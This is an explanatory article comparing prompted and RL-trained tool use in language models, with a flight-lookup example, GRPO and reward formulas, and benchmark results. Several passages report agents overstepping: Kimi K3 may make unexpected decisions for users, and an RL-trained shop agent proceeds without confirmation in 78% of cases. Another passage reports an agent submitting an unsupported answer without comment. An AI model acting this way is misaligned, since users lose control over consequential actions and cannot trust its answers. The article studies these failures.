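# Prompted and reinforcement-learned tool use in language models

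## How a language model uses a tool, and what prompting and training each change

A large language model is a program that continues text. On its own it can only write, and its output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. Tool use connects the model to other software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a database, or an airline's programming interface (API). The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives two examples of requests that benefit from tools. A model without tools has trouble naming today's president because its training data end at some date, but a single search would provide the answer. It also can't move all the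 research papers in a downloads folder to another directory, because that requires acting on a computer.

Developers can get a model to use tools well by describing the tools and giving instructions in the prompt, or by training the model on tool use beforehand. This training is usually either imitation of example transcripts or reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many papers claim that a prompted model relies on what it already knows and copes badly when a tool returns something unexpected, while RL teaches it to adapt. Judging that claim requires knowing what each method changes in the loop by which a model calls a tool.

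### The loop, and a call that fails

Suppose a user asks whether flight 482 will leave on time tomorrow. The developer has given the model a tool called `get_flight_status`, and the prompt contains a tool description, which gives the tool's name, purpose and two parameters, `flight` and `date`. The exchange runs as follows.

1. The model reads everything in its context: the developer's instructions, the tool description and the question.
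2. It writes a call, `get_flight_status(flight="482", date="2026-12-06")`, between markers that the surrounding software recognises.
3. That software, the orchestrator, picks the call out of the text, runs the program and collects the tool reply.
4. The orchestrator appends the reply to the context, after the call, and the model continues from there.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a response with no call in it, which goes to the user.

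The model never accesses the airline's computer directly. In the 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert describes current systems as weights, tools and a "harness". The harness is the software around the weights that assembles the prompt, runs the loop, shortens the context when it grows too long and limits what the model may access.

Now suppose that the airline has changed its interface. The tool reply is an error message: the parameter "date" is no longer valid, and "departure_date" must be used. The tool description in the prompt still lists the old name. The model has to write something next, and its options fall into five groups:

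- correct the call, with `departure_date` in place of `date`;
- repeat the call unchanged, and get the same error;
- switch to another tool, for instance a web search for the flight;
- stop, and tell the user that the lookup failed;
- invent an answer, such as "the flight is on time", with no data behind it.

Correcting the call is clearly the best option here because the reply includes the fix. If the call had simply timed out, the model could reasonably repeat it, and if the airline had withdrawn the tool, the model would do better to switch to another tool or stop. Inventing an answer would be wrong in all three cases.

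### The policy

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts on an environment without seeing its full state. In the flight example the hidden state includes the airline's database and the current version of its interface. The model has only an outdated description of that interface, plus whatever the tool returns. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the conditions under which agents use tools, writes the model's rule for choosing its next action as

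π_θ(a_t | h_t), where h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t).

Here a_t is the action at step t, and each o is an observation, meaning text that the model receives. The first observation holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the request, and later ones hold tool replies. The observations and the model's past actions form the history h_t, which the model reads as its prompt. The policy π_θ, where θ stands for the model's weights, assigns a probability to every possible next action given the history, so after the error message each of the five groups above has some probability. For example, a model might correct the call in 70 out of 100 attempts and invent an answer in five.

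Papers define an action slightly differently. *ProgAgent* (2026) and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) include both tool calls and natural-language replies, while the formal definition in AgentRobustBench covers only tool calls. The wider definition suits the flight example better because it treats stopping and telling the user as an action, which training can make more or less likely.

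An action is also a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If the action consists of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, its probability is a product:

π_θ(a_t | h_t) = π_θ(y_1 | h_t) × π_θ(y_2 | h_t, y_1) × …

The corrected call therefore differs from a repeat of the first call by only a token or two. In the history, the tool description and the first call contain `date`, while the most recent reply contains `departure_date`. Whether the model recovers depends on the probabilities its weights assign to the next token given this conflicting text.

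The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes past rewards in the history h, as RL textbooks do, but AgentRobustBench leaves them out. In ordinary use, a deployed model gets a tool reply after each call but no reward. Papers use the word "feedback" for both. A tool reply enters h and can change the next action, while a reward is a number that a training program uses to change θ, normally after the attempt is over.

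### Changing the history and changing the weights

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research into prompting, supervised tool learning and reward-driven policy learning. In the notation above, prompting changes h but not θ, while the other two change θ.

**Prompting** covers any change to the text the model receives. A developer might add a rule telling the model to read an error message and correct the call before giving up, or include a worked example of such a correction. The developer might also add the missing `departure_date` to the tool description to prevent the error. These changes take effect immediately and last until someone deletes the text. They work only through the model's existing weights, which is the starting point for the argument about the limits of prompting.

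The setup around a model's weights can still have a very large effect on its score. Lambert's lecture reports an NVIDIA experiment, Polar, on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. With identical weights, the model scored 3.8 through one harness (Codex) and 34.6 through another (Qwen Code). A harness changes more than the wording of the prompt, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of prompting alone. The researchers then applied the same RL method on the same tasks through each harness. The score rose by 22.6 points through Codex and by 0.6 through Qwen Code, which the model already handled fluently. The apparent gain from training thus depends on the history format used to measure it.

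**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model on transcripts of tool use. It adjusts θ to raise the sum of log π_θ(a_t | h_t) over the actions in the transcripts, which makes the recorded actions more probable given the preceding histories. According to Lambert, SFT teaches basic formatting and tool selection, and is often enough to establish the skill.

**Reinforcement learning** supplies tasks instead of transcripts. The model works through a task from start to finish, with all its calls and replies, and this complete attempt is a rollout. A checker then gives the rollout a reward. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) writes a rollout as

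τ = (I, q, a_0, o_0, …, a_k),

with I for the instruction, q for the question and o for the tool replies. In the simplest case the reward r(τ) is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training changes θ so as to raise the average reward over rollouts that the model itself produces.

In the flight example, SFT and RL differ in where the histories come from. An SFT transcript might show another model or a person calling the tool correctly the first time, so the model being trained gets no practice at responding to the error. In RL, a model that tends to repeat the failed call will do so in many of its own rollouts, and those will receive less reward than the ones in which it happens to switch to `departure_date`. But with the usual single reward at the end, a rollout that repeats the bad call twice before correcting it receives the same reward of 1 as one that corrects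 it immediately, unless the designer adds a penalty.

SFT can also use transcripts that contain mistakes, however. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes transcripts in which the developers kept the faulty steps but left them out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If a transcript contained a call with the wrong parameter, the error message and the corrected call, this training would teach the model to make the correction without teaching it to make the mistake. Some of the difference between SFT and RL in the literature may therefore come from whether the transcripts contain mistakes.

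Both kinds of training also commonly leave the tool replies out of the loss. Lambert explains that these tokens come from an outside system and the model should not learn to predict them. The GLM-5 team computed the loss only on the model's own tokens in its RL on agent tasks. Both methods therefore teach the model what to write after the airline's computer replies, without directly teaching it what the reply will be.

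The weights of a model trained with RL stay fixed while it is in use, as a prompted model's do, so it does not keep learning from its errors. Both models can react to the error message only because it is now in the history. If a second user asks about another flight tomorrow, in a fresh context with the same outdated tool description, the trained model may well write `date` again. RL can make it quicker to correct itself, but someone still has to fix the description or give the system a memory.

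### Prompted after training

In 2022, prompting and training were fairly distinct approaches to tool use. Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls, by prompting models that had not been trained specifically to use tools. By late 2026, the leading models have been through extensive RL on tool use before any user prompts them, so describing them as "prompted" means they were prompted after that training.

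The laboratories' own documents show this change. OpenAI (2025) announced in April that it had trained o3 and o4-mini through RL to use tools and to reason about when to use them. Three months later, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) described the training of an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. The team collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, and had models carry out tasks with them in a simulator whose replies included partial failures and edge cases. A judge model discarded the attempts that missed the success criteria, and the team used the rest for SFT, followed by RL in real and synthetic environments.

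GLM-5 went through a similar sequence in early 2026. It was trained with SFT, then RL on reasoning, then RL on coding and search agents, and then general RL. The reasoning stage already included problems to be solved with tools, and the coding part alone used more than 10,000 environments in which a program could verify success. Lambert's lecture puts the number of sandboxes for the Kimi K3 model of July 2026 at over 51 million. These are isolated computers in which the model could act during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models learn through RL to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but its short account of training does not mention tools.

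These pipelines also make SFT and RL harder to separate. The GLM-5 team used RL-trained expert models to improve its SFT transcripts, so part of what the model imitated came from RL. The Kimi K2 procedure keeps successful attempts and discards the rest, so it already selects by outcome, as RL with a reward of 1 or 0 does.

Someone who prompts a finished model benefits from this earlier RL but can't easily tell how much of the model's skill comes from it. Lambert quotes NVIDIA's scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which suggest that the contribution varies by task. On TauBench Telecom, where an agent must serve a simulated customer by calling tools, the model scored 55.7 after SFT and 82.7 after RL. On SWE-Bench Verified, the same step added only 2.3 points, from 63.5 to 65.8.

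Prompting is still useful for such models, sometimes to restrict what they do, which is the opposite of its purpose in the early papers. Kimi (2026) warns that K3, because of its training on long and difficult tasks, may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets minor issues or ambiguous requests. The company advises putting stricter limits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. In the flight example, that might mean an instruction to correct a rejected parameter but never to rebook the passenger. Kimi also warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the harness does not return the model's earlier reasoning to the history, because K3 was trained with that reasoning included.

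Researchers who want to separate the effects of prompting and training therefore mostly use small open models, mainly of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They can prompt one copy of a starting model, train other copies, and run all of them on the same tasks. Cost is one obvious reason for the small size. According to Lambert, a standard RL run for a 9-billion-parameter terminal agent took eight nodes of H100 processors for two to three days, plus about $3,150 for sandboxes, and few laboratories can afford baselines trained from scratch. For comparison, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active at a time, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion in total.

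Developers have usually tuned even the small starting models to follow instructions, but the experimenter at least knows what the last round of training added. The drawback of using small models is that a prompted 7-billion-parameter model may fail on the flight example because it lacks a general skill that a much larger model has, such as reading an error message carefully. When a prompted frontier model gets the same example right, it may be because of RL that its developer carried out months earlier.

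## The case that prompting is limited by what the model already knows

*Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the bluntest versions of the claim. The paper presents an RL method for models that call tools by writing Python code. Its introduction argues that prompting methods "rely entirely on the internal knowledge" of the model to decide how to use tools, which makes them "inherently unable to adapt" to the varied and unpredictable feedback of real environments. Its review of earlier work repeats the point and also attributes the limitation to the fixed structure of the prompts.

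Neither passage argues for this claim at length, but there is a reasonable argument for it. A prompt is written before the tool replies. It can cover the failures its writer expects, such as a timeout or an empty result, but real services fail in more ways than anyone lists in advance. When an unlisted failure occurs, the model's next action depends on the tendencies already in its weights. Those tendencies may be poor, because a model that learned mostly from ordinary text has seen few examples of an agent making a call, getting an error and changing course. Longer instructions would help only with the failures their writer expected, whereas training on real replies would change the tendencies themselves.

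### The prompting methods it targets

Zhang and colleagues name several systems, mostly from 2022 and 2023, that differ in whether the model receives the result of one tool call before making the next.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with transcripts in which a person had written out thoughts, actions and the resulting observations. A thought is text that has no effect outside the model but stays in the history, so later actions can build on it. For HotpotQA, a set of questions requiring facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the prompt held six transcripts, and the model could search for a page, look up a phrase within it, or finish with an answer. Some of the example thoughts showed what to do after a poor result ("maybe I can search/look up x instead"). A ReAct agent that received the `departure_date` error from the flight example would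 read it before writing anything else.

Several systems from 2023 planned every step before running any tool. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) split the work into four stages: ChatGPT wrote a complete list of tasks, ChatGPT chose a specialised model for each, ordinary software ran the models, and ChatGPT composed a response from the results. Where one task needed another's output, the plan held a placeholder for the software to fill in. *Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write a sequence of module names, such as a text detector followed by knowledge retrieval and a solution generator, and then ran the modules in that order. The paper's formula for the plan includes the question, the instructions, the tool descriptions, constraints on the order and some worked examples, but no tool output.

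In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) gave OpenAI's code model Codex a question about a picture and the specification of some image-analysis functions, and Codex returned a single Python program. The program can branch on the functions' results, but Codex had to write every branch before any function had run. For the request "drink with zero alcohol", the program goes through the drinks in a photograph, uses another model to check whether each one contains alcohol, and returns the first for which the answer is no.

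On the flight question, a system that plans first would send `date`, get the error and have no step where the model could correct the call. The final stage of HuggingGPT might report the failure. Zhang and colleagues are right about these systems, but the cause is the harness, which runs the whole plan before it returns a reply to the model. The same model could read the error in a ReAct loop.

Taken literally, the claim that a prompted model cannot adapt is false for ReAct, because the tool's reply enters the history and can change the next action. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With one worked example, it bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of cases, compared with 28.7% for an agent trained by imitation and RL. This is not a fair comparison of prompting and RL, because the trained agent did not start from a model like PaLM, but it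 does show a prompted model choosing its next step based on pages it had never seen.

The same paper also shows that such a model can adapt badly. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA attempts and traced 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. They attributed another 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected that their decoding method, which always picks the most probable next token, caused some of these loops.

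### Facts about the tool

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "internal knowledge", which can mean facts about the tool, judgement of when a tool is needed, or habits of responding to its output. Facts are the easiest of these to put in a prompt. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu et al., 2023), an early survey, treated a thorough understanding of what a tool does as a prerequisite for using it. It also reported, from tests on 18 tools, that models such as ChatGPT could use them effectively with simple prompting.

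In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models on tools the models couldn't already know. They renamed 200 commands for Google's cloud service, then asked models to carry out 50 tasks that each needed at least two commands. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong commands. With no help, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13. The best set of worked examples raised this to 0.19, and documentation alone raised it to 0.45. Adding worked examples to the documentation didn't raise the score further.

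One of their cases shows how a model's internal knowledge can mislead it. A task required the model to set a port, but the worked examples in its prompt did not cover that option. The model wrote `-P`, which is correct for the familiar Linux command `scp`, but the new tool required `--port`. When the prompt included the documentation, the model used the correct flag.

A score of 0.45 still leaves many wrong commands. In the same experiment, performance improved as the documentation grew to about 600 words and then declined, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble with long texts. Documentation can also be thin or wrong. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with tools that have minimal or noisy documentation and improves the documentation by trying the tools out. In the flight example, the tool description is out of date, but the error message contains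 the missing fact. A prompted model therefore doesn't depend on its weights for facts of this kind, provided that someone or something puts them in the history.

### Judgement of when a tool is needed

Whether a question needs a tool depends partly on the model. Searching for a fact the model already knows gains nothing and may introduce an error. In *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023) argue that both prompting and supervised fine-tuning tend to make models use tools indiscriminately. They counted a question as needing a tool only if the untrained model failed to answer it correctly by itself.

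Qiao and colleagues found that calling a tool on every question can lower a model's score. They trained one copy of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, only on answers and another only on tool calls. On arithmetic problems from the ASDiv dataset, the copy that always called a calculator scored 68.6, and the one that never did scored 44.0. On factual questions from T-REx, where the tool was a separate question-answering model, the copy that always called it scored 41.7, and the one that never did scored 53.1. Copies trained to choose when to call the tool scored highest on both datasets, with 73.4 on ASDiv and 54.6 on T-REx.

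No tool description could contain this information, because it concerns the model's own weights. Judgement is therefore more likely than facts to be something only training can improve. But the experiment does not compare trained judgement with prompted judgement, because the prompted baselines answered without tools.

A harness can also provide some of the benefit without training. Yao and colleagues had PaLM answer each question 21 times from memory and switched to ReAct, which searches Wikipedia, only when the most common answer came up in fewer than half of the attempts. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this rule gave 64.6% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for always using ReAct and 60.4% for always taking the most common answer from memory. The harness decided when to search, treating disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model lacked the answer. For the flight question this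 decision is easy, because no model's weights contain tomorrow's departures.

### Habits of reacting to replies

The argument against prompting is most plausible when "internal knowledge" means the model's habits after a tool replies. Evidence about self-correction bears on this version of the argument. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that models of the time struggled to fix their reasoning without outside feedback. It recommends using such feedback where it exists, and cites work in which models used the results of running code to repair it, and search engines and calculators to check their answers. Tool replies are feedback of this kind. The finding is therefore a reason to expect trouble when a tool returns plausible but false data, because nothing signals a mistake, but not when it returns an explicit error message.

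A failure to correct an error can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and does not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by inserting the same mistake either into the user's message or into the beginning of the model's own response. He then computed a "blind spot" for each model:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | mistake in the model's response) / P(correct | mistake in the user's message).

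Fourteen open models, none of them trained for long reasoning, could often correct a mistake when it came from the user but often failed to correct the same mistake in their own text. Their average blind spot, meaning the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake was the model's own, was 64.5%. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the mistake was the user's and in 28% when it was its own would have a blind spot of 65%.

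Tsui traces this habit to training data. The median example in common instruction-tuning datasets contained no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while the median examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, but adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% without any fine-tuning.

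The figures come from inserted mistakes, and the effect looks smaller for mistakes that models make themselves. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Missing knowledge could explain many of the errors they missed.

### The weaker claim

A weaker claim still holds. Training fixes how the model responds to any given history before the task begins, and a prompt can only draw on those responses. In the flight example, a developer could add the instruction "if the server rejects a parameter, use the name it suggests". This would work only if the model already follows such instructions reliably several steps into a task, with the old parameter name still in its context.

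The best evidence for this comes from a task without tools. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to revise short texts until they met requirements such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program correctly listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the first draft does not explain the gap. When both models started from drafts written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%.

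Jiang and colleagues then held the drafts constant and varied only the number of words that the feedback told the model to add or remove. Each model responded in a characteristic pattern, which they measured on 24 texts and found again on 48 others. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between removing 10 words and adding 20. Post-training changed these patterns differently in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning largely removed a tendency to ignore requests for small cuts, while in Qwen3 8B it led to fewer edits that made the error worse but more that left the length unchanged. In all the tasks, failed attempts often returned to an earlier draft, much as ReAct's failed searches repeated earlier actions.

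Revising a paragraph differs from calling an API, and real error messages are rarely as complete as this feedback. But if models differ this much in how they respond to perfect feedback, better error messages alone will not make a weak model reliable.

Studies of tool use also suggest that prompting is limited by what the model already knows. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same HuggingGPT planning prompt. GPT-3.5 planned 18.18% of multi-step requests correctly, and GPT-4 planned 41.36%. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful transcripts, ReAct became the best of the four methods at both sizes.

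Worked examples in a prompt may also transfer to new tasks less well than they seem to. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in a simulated household to the close similarity between the example problems and the task, and reports that changes as small as using synonyms could hurt performance. If examples of error recovery are limited in the same way, showing a model how to handle a renamed parameter might not help it much when the airline withdraws the tool.

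Even if the weaker claim is true, a prompted model may react well to tool replies. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed the revision task, though it received no further training for it. The claim applies equally to a model that has just finished RL. So the disagreement is over whether RL on tool replies changes the weights so that the model reacts better than it did before, and whether a good prompt could have produced the same reactions without that training.

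### What Tool-R1 tested

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim about unexpected replies only indirectly, by measuring how often models gave the right final answer on GAIA, a benchmark of 446 tasks that involve web searches and files such as spreadsheets. Some searches will have returned unhelpful results, but the researchers did not inject errors or change the tools, and they did not report separate scores for attempts in which a tool returned something unexpected. The gain of about ten points after training could come from better queries or more reliable code as well as from better recovery after unexpected replies.

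The paper gives examples of recovery itself. In one, the task was to find when someone had added a "Regression" label to an old issue in a software project on GitHub. The untrained Qwen2.5-14B made one search, which returned the date an issue was closed but nothing about the label, and submitted that date as a guess. The trained version was more persistent. It found nothing at first, tried the project's web page without success, and searched again in different words. But this last search also returned only the date the issue was closed. The model submitted it as the date of the label without comment, and the paper counts the answer as correct.

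Another example shows the trained model relying directly on internal knowledge. When it tried to look up Eliud Kipchoge's marathon record, the Wikipedia tool returned a message that the page didn't exist and suggested a different query. The model wrote that it already knew the time and continued. Its next search, for "Moon perigee", also failed, so it tried again with "Moon" and got a result.

The prompt may also have contributed to this behaviour. The Tool-R1 system prompt includes instructions on how to react to tool replies: the model must never repeat a call with exactly the same parameters, must wait for unpredictable output before making a call that depends on it, and must not give up. Zhang and colleagues did not report what happens without these instructions.

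## The case that reinforcement learning teaches a model to act on feedback

When a model in training calls a live tool, some of its calls fail. If what the model does next leads to success, RL makes it more likely to do the same in future. The case for RL is that, with enough practice, the model will respond well even to failures that no prompt writer foresaw. Whether it does depends mostly on which rollouts occur in training and what the reward measures.

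### One step of training

Zhang and colleagues trained Tool-R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several rollouts on the same task. Suppose the flight question is a training task, the tool description is still out of date, and the model produces four rollouts. All four send `date` and get the error message. Rollouts 1 and 4 switch to `departure_date` and answer correctly. Rollout 2 repeats the failed call until it runs out of turns, and rollout 3 invents a departure time.

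1. A checker scores the rollouts 1, 0, 0 and 1.
2. The training program computes an advantage for each rollout, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, over the four rewards. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
3. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The program changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.
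4. The updated model attempts new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Because the whole rollout shares one advantage, training also reinforces the mistaken first call in rollouts 1 and 4. But the same call appears in rollouts 2 and 3 with an advantage of −1, so the effects roughly cancel. (They cancel exactly only if the rollouts are equally long, because Zhang and colleagues divide each rollout's contribution by its length.) The rollouts differ in what the model did after the error message, so training makes the correction more likely and the repeat and the invention less likely, without anyone having to write down the right reaction.

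Two devices keep each update small. The first is clipping. For each token, the program tracks the ratio ρ between its probability under the new weights and under the old ones, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

With ε = 0.2, if a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10, the update stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.12. A second limit is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the starting model.

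The training program keeps the error message out of the loss by masking its tokens, which means multiplying their contribution by zero. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a search engine, with and without masking, and tested it on seven sets of factual questions. On average, it gave exactly the right answer to 43.1% of them when trained with masking and 34.3% without it.

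### Recovery has to occur in training

If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) GRPO can therefore teach recovery from a failure only if some rollouts encounter that failure and some of those recover. If a tool fails at random and only the rollouts without the failure succeed, training will make the bad reactions less likely, but it has no good reaction to reinforce.

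The chance of a useful group is easy to calculate when every rollout meets the failure. If each recovers independently with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts, 94% of groups are useful when p = 0.3, but fewer than 8% are when p = 0.01. RL therefore also depends on what the model already knows, since it can't reinforce a reaction that the starting model never tries. Whether RL can still add abilities is a separate question.

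Tool-R1 shows how much the choice of training tasks matters. Before training, Zhang and colleagues had the starting model answer each candidate question ten times and kept only those it got right in 20% to 80% of attempts. On GAIA, the benchmark of web and file tasks, training with GRPO without this filter lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.30% to 9.09%. With the filter, the score rose to 16.36%. The reported percentages imply a test set of 165 tasks, so the rise from 17 correct answers to 27 is more convincing than the fall from 17 to 15, which could be chance.

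Ordinary tools may not fail often enough, or in enough different ways, to provide this practice. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool replies across nine public benchmarks, and 24,510 of them, about 14%, were errors. The researchers sorted the errors into eight families and injected them into training tasks, drawing evenly from each family so that the model would see rare errors often enough to learn from them. They kept a task with an injected error only if it had a recovery they could verify.

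*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model while making between 0% and 10% of its tool calls fail at random. The model's test score held up at failure rates of up to 5%, but at higher rates too few rollouts succeeded to provide a reliable reward. A rollout with ten calls has a 40% chance of at least one failure at the 5% rate and a 65% chance at the 10% rate. The result shows that RL tolerates some failures, but the test measured only overall success, so it doesn't show that the model learned to recover from them.

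Developers also deliberately remove some failures from training. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training the agent model ROME, most harmful rollouts came from noise such as temporary API failures, inconsistent tool replies and repeated invalid calls. Learning from them could make the model's performance collapse. In *OpenForge RL*, a system for training models inside the harnesses they will be used with, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) discarded every rollout that ended in a network fault, a harness crash or a timeout, because such a rollout may begin with correct steps and still get a bad score. This is sensible when the model could have done nothing about the fault. But if developers also filter out temporary API failures, they remove rollouts from which the model could have learned to wait and try again.

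*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach and creates more chances to recover. According to the paper, smaller models often respond to an error by repeating invalid calls, and standard RL reduces such a rollout to a single low reward. Fission-GRPO takes a failed rollout, adds a diagnosis of the error written by a second model, and has the model in training continue from there several times. Every rollout in the new group starts after the failure, so the method compares only the model's reactions to it. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, the method raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

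### What the reward counts

Zhang and colleagues' reward for a rollout is

R = answer + 0.3 × (share of code blocks that parse) + 0.3 × (share of parsed blocks that run without an error).

A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, scores the answer 1, 0.5 or 0. If a rollout has four blocks of code, one call fails, the model being trained corrects it, and the answer is right, the total reward is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 1.525. A rollout with the right answer and no errors gets 1.6, and one with clean code and a wrong answer gets 0.6. Compared with the error-free rollout, the recovered error lowers the reward by only 0.075, while the wrong answer lowers it by 1.

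But GRPO can magnify that small penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with rewards of 1.6, 1.525, 0.6 and 0.6, the recovered rollout has an advantage of +0.92 and the clean one +1.08, so training encourages both. If all four answers are right and the rewards are 1.6, 1.6, 1.525 and 1.525, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training discourages the two recovered rollouts as strongly as it discouraged the invented departure time in the first example. Tool-R1 mostly avoids such groups by dropping questions that the model nearly always gets right.

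The penalty applies only to code that fails to parse or run. A web search that runs but returns nothing useful is not penalized, so the model learns from that kind of feedback only through the final answer. Adding the two code terms to the filtered version of Tool-R1 raised its GAIA score from 16.36% to 18.79%, which is four more tasks solved.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score individual calls instead of final answers. Each training example includes a reference call, and the model earns credit for matching its tool name, parameter names and values. The program adds up these points and rescales the sum to between −3 and +3. The model also earns a separate point for using the correct output format.

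Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object that this sum gives credit for arguments sent to the wrong tool. They propose a gated reward, which counts the arguments only if the model chose the right tool. To see the difference in the flight example, suppose the error message is already in the history and the reference is a call to `get_flight_status` with `flight` and `departure_date`.

| The model's call | Name | Parameter names | Values | Additive reward | Gated reward |
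|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 1 | 1 | 2 | +3 | 1 |
| Right tool, but `date` again | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
| `rebook_flight` with the right arguments | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1.5 | 0 |

The additive reward gives a higher score for rebooking the passenger's flight than for looking up its status with an outdated parameter name. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 4,000 examples with each reward. The model trained with the gated reward scored 66.67% on API-Bank, another test of tool calls, and 59.62% on BFCL, compared with 64.32% and 57.73% for the model trained with the additive reward. The gains from gating are modest, perhaps because models seldom choose the wrong tool and still fill in the right arguments.

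Unlike Tool-R1, both methods cut each recorded conversation into single steps, and this difference matters more for learning from feedback. The model receives the conversation so far, writes one call and is scored on how closely the call matches the reference. It never has to respond to the result of its own call, because the next step starts from the recorded conversation. As in SFT, the model can learn to recover only from errors that appear in the recordings. A call that would have worked also loses points if it differs from the reference.

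Scoring a model's calls against reference calls doesn't require running the tool, so training is inexpensive and API outages can't corrupt it. This method also gives partial credit at every step, whereas a reward for the final answer can leave every attempt in a group with a score of zero. However, the model practises only choosing the next call, and gets no practice at finishing a task after a bad call.

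RL can also make an agent respond worse to feedback if the reward omits part of the desired behavior. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter agent for a simulated shop, with simulated users who always said everything the agent needed. The reward checked only the final state of the shop's database. The researchers then hid the user's "yes" when the agent asked for confirmation. The untrained agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead without an answer in 18%. After training, it went ahead without an answer in 78%. A missing reply had never affected the reward in training, so the agent learned to ignore it.

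### Prompted and trained versions of the same model

Comparing a prompted model with an RL-trained copy of it directly tests the case for RL. Zhang and colleagues did this on GAIA with two sizes of Qwen2.5, using about 1,300 training questions and no example transcripts. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.30% to 19.39% (17 to 32 tasks), and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 15.15% to 26.67% (25 to 44 tasks).

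These are large gains for so little data. However, a prompted GPT-4o scored 33.40% in a different harness, so switching to a stronger model helped more than training the weaker one. The trained models also beat two models of similar size, which scored 15.15% and 16.97% after other researchers fine-tuned them on 20,000 questions with transcripts from GPT-4o. Those two had different starting models, so the comparison is weak evidence about RL and SFT as methods.

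Jin and colleagues' experiment has better controls. They gave every search method the same Wikipedia pages from 2018, the same retrieval program and three passages per search. They trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on those two datasets and five held-out ones. The reward was 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores over the seven datasets.

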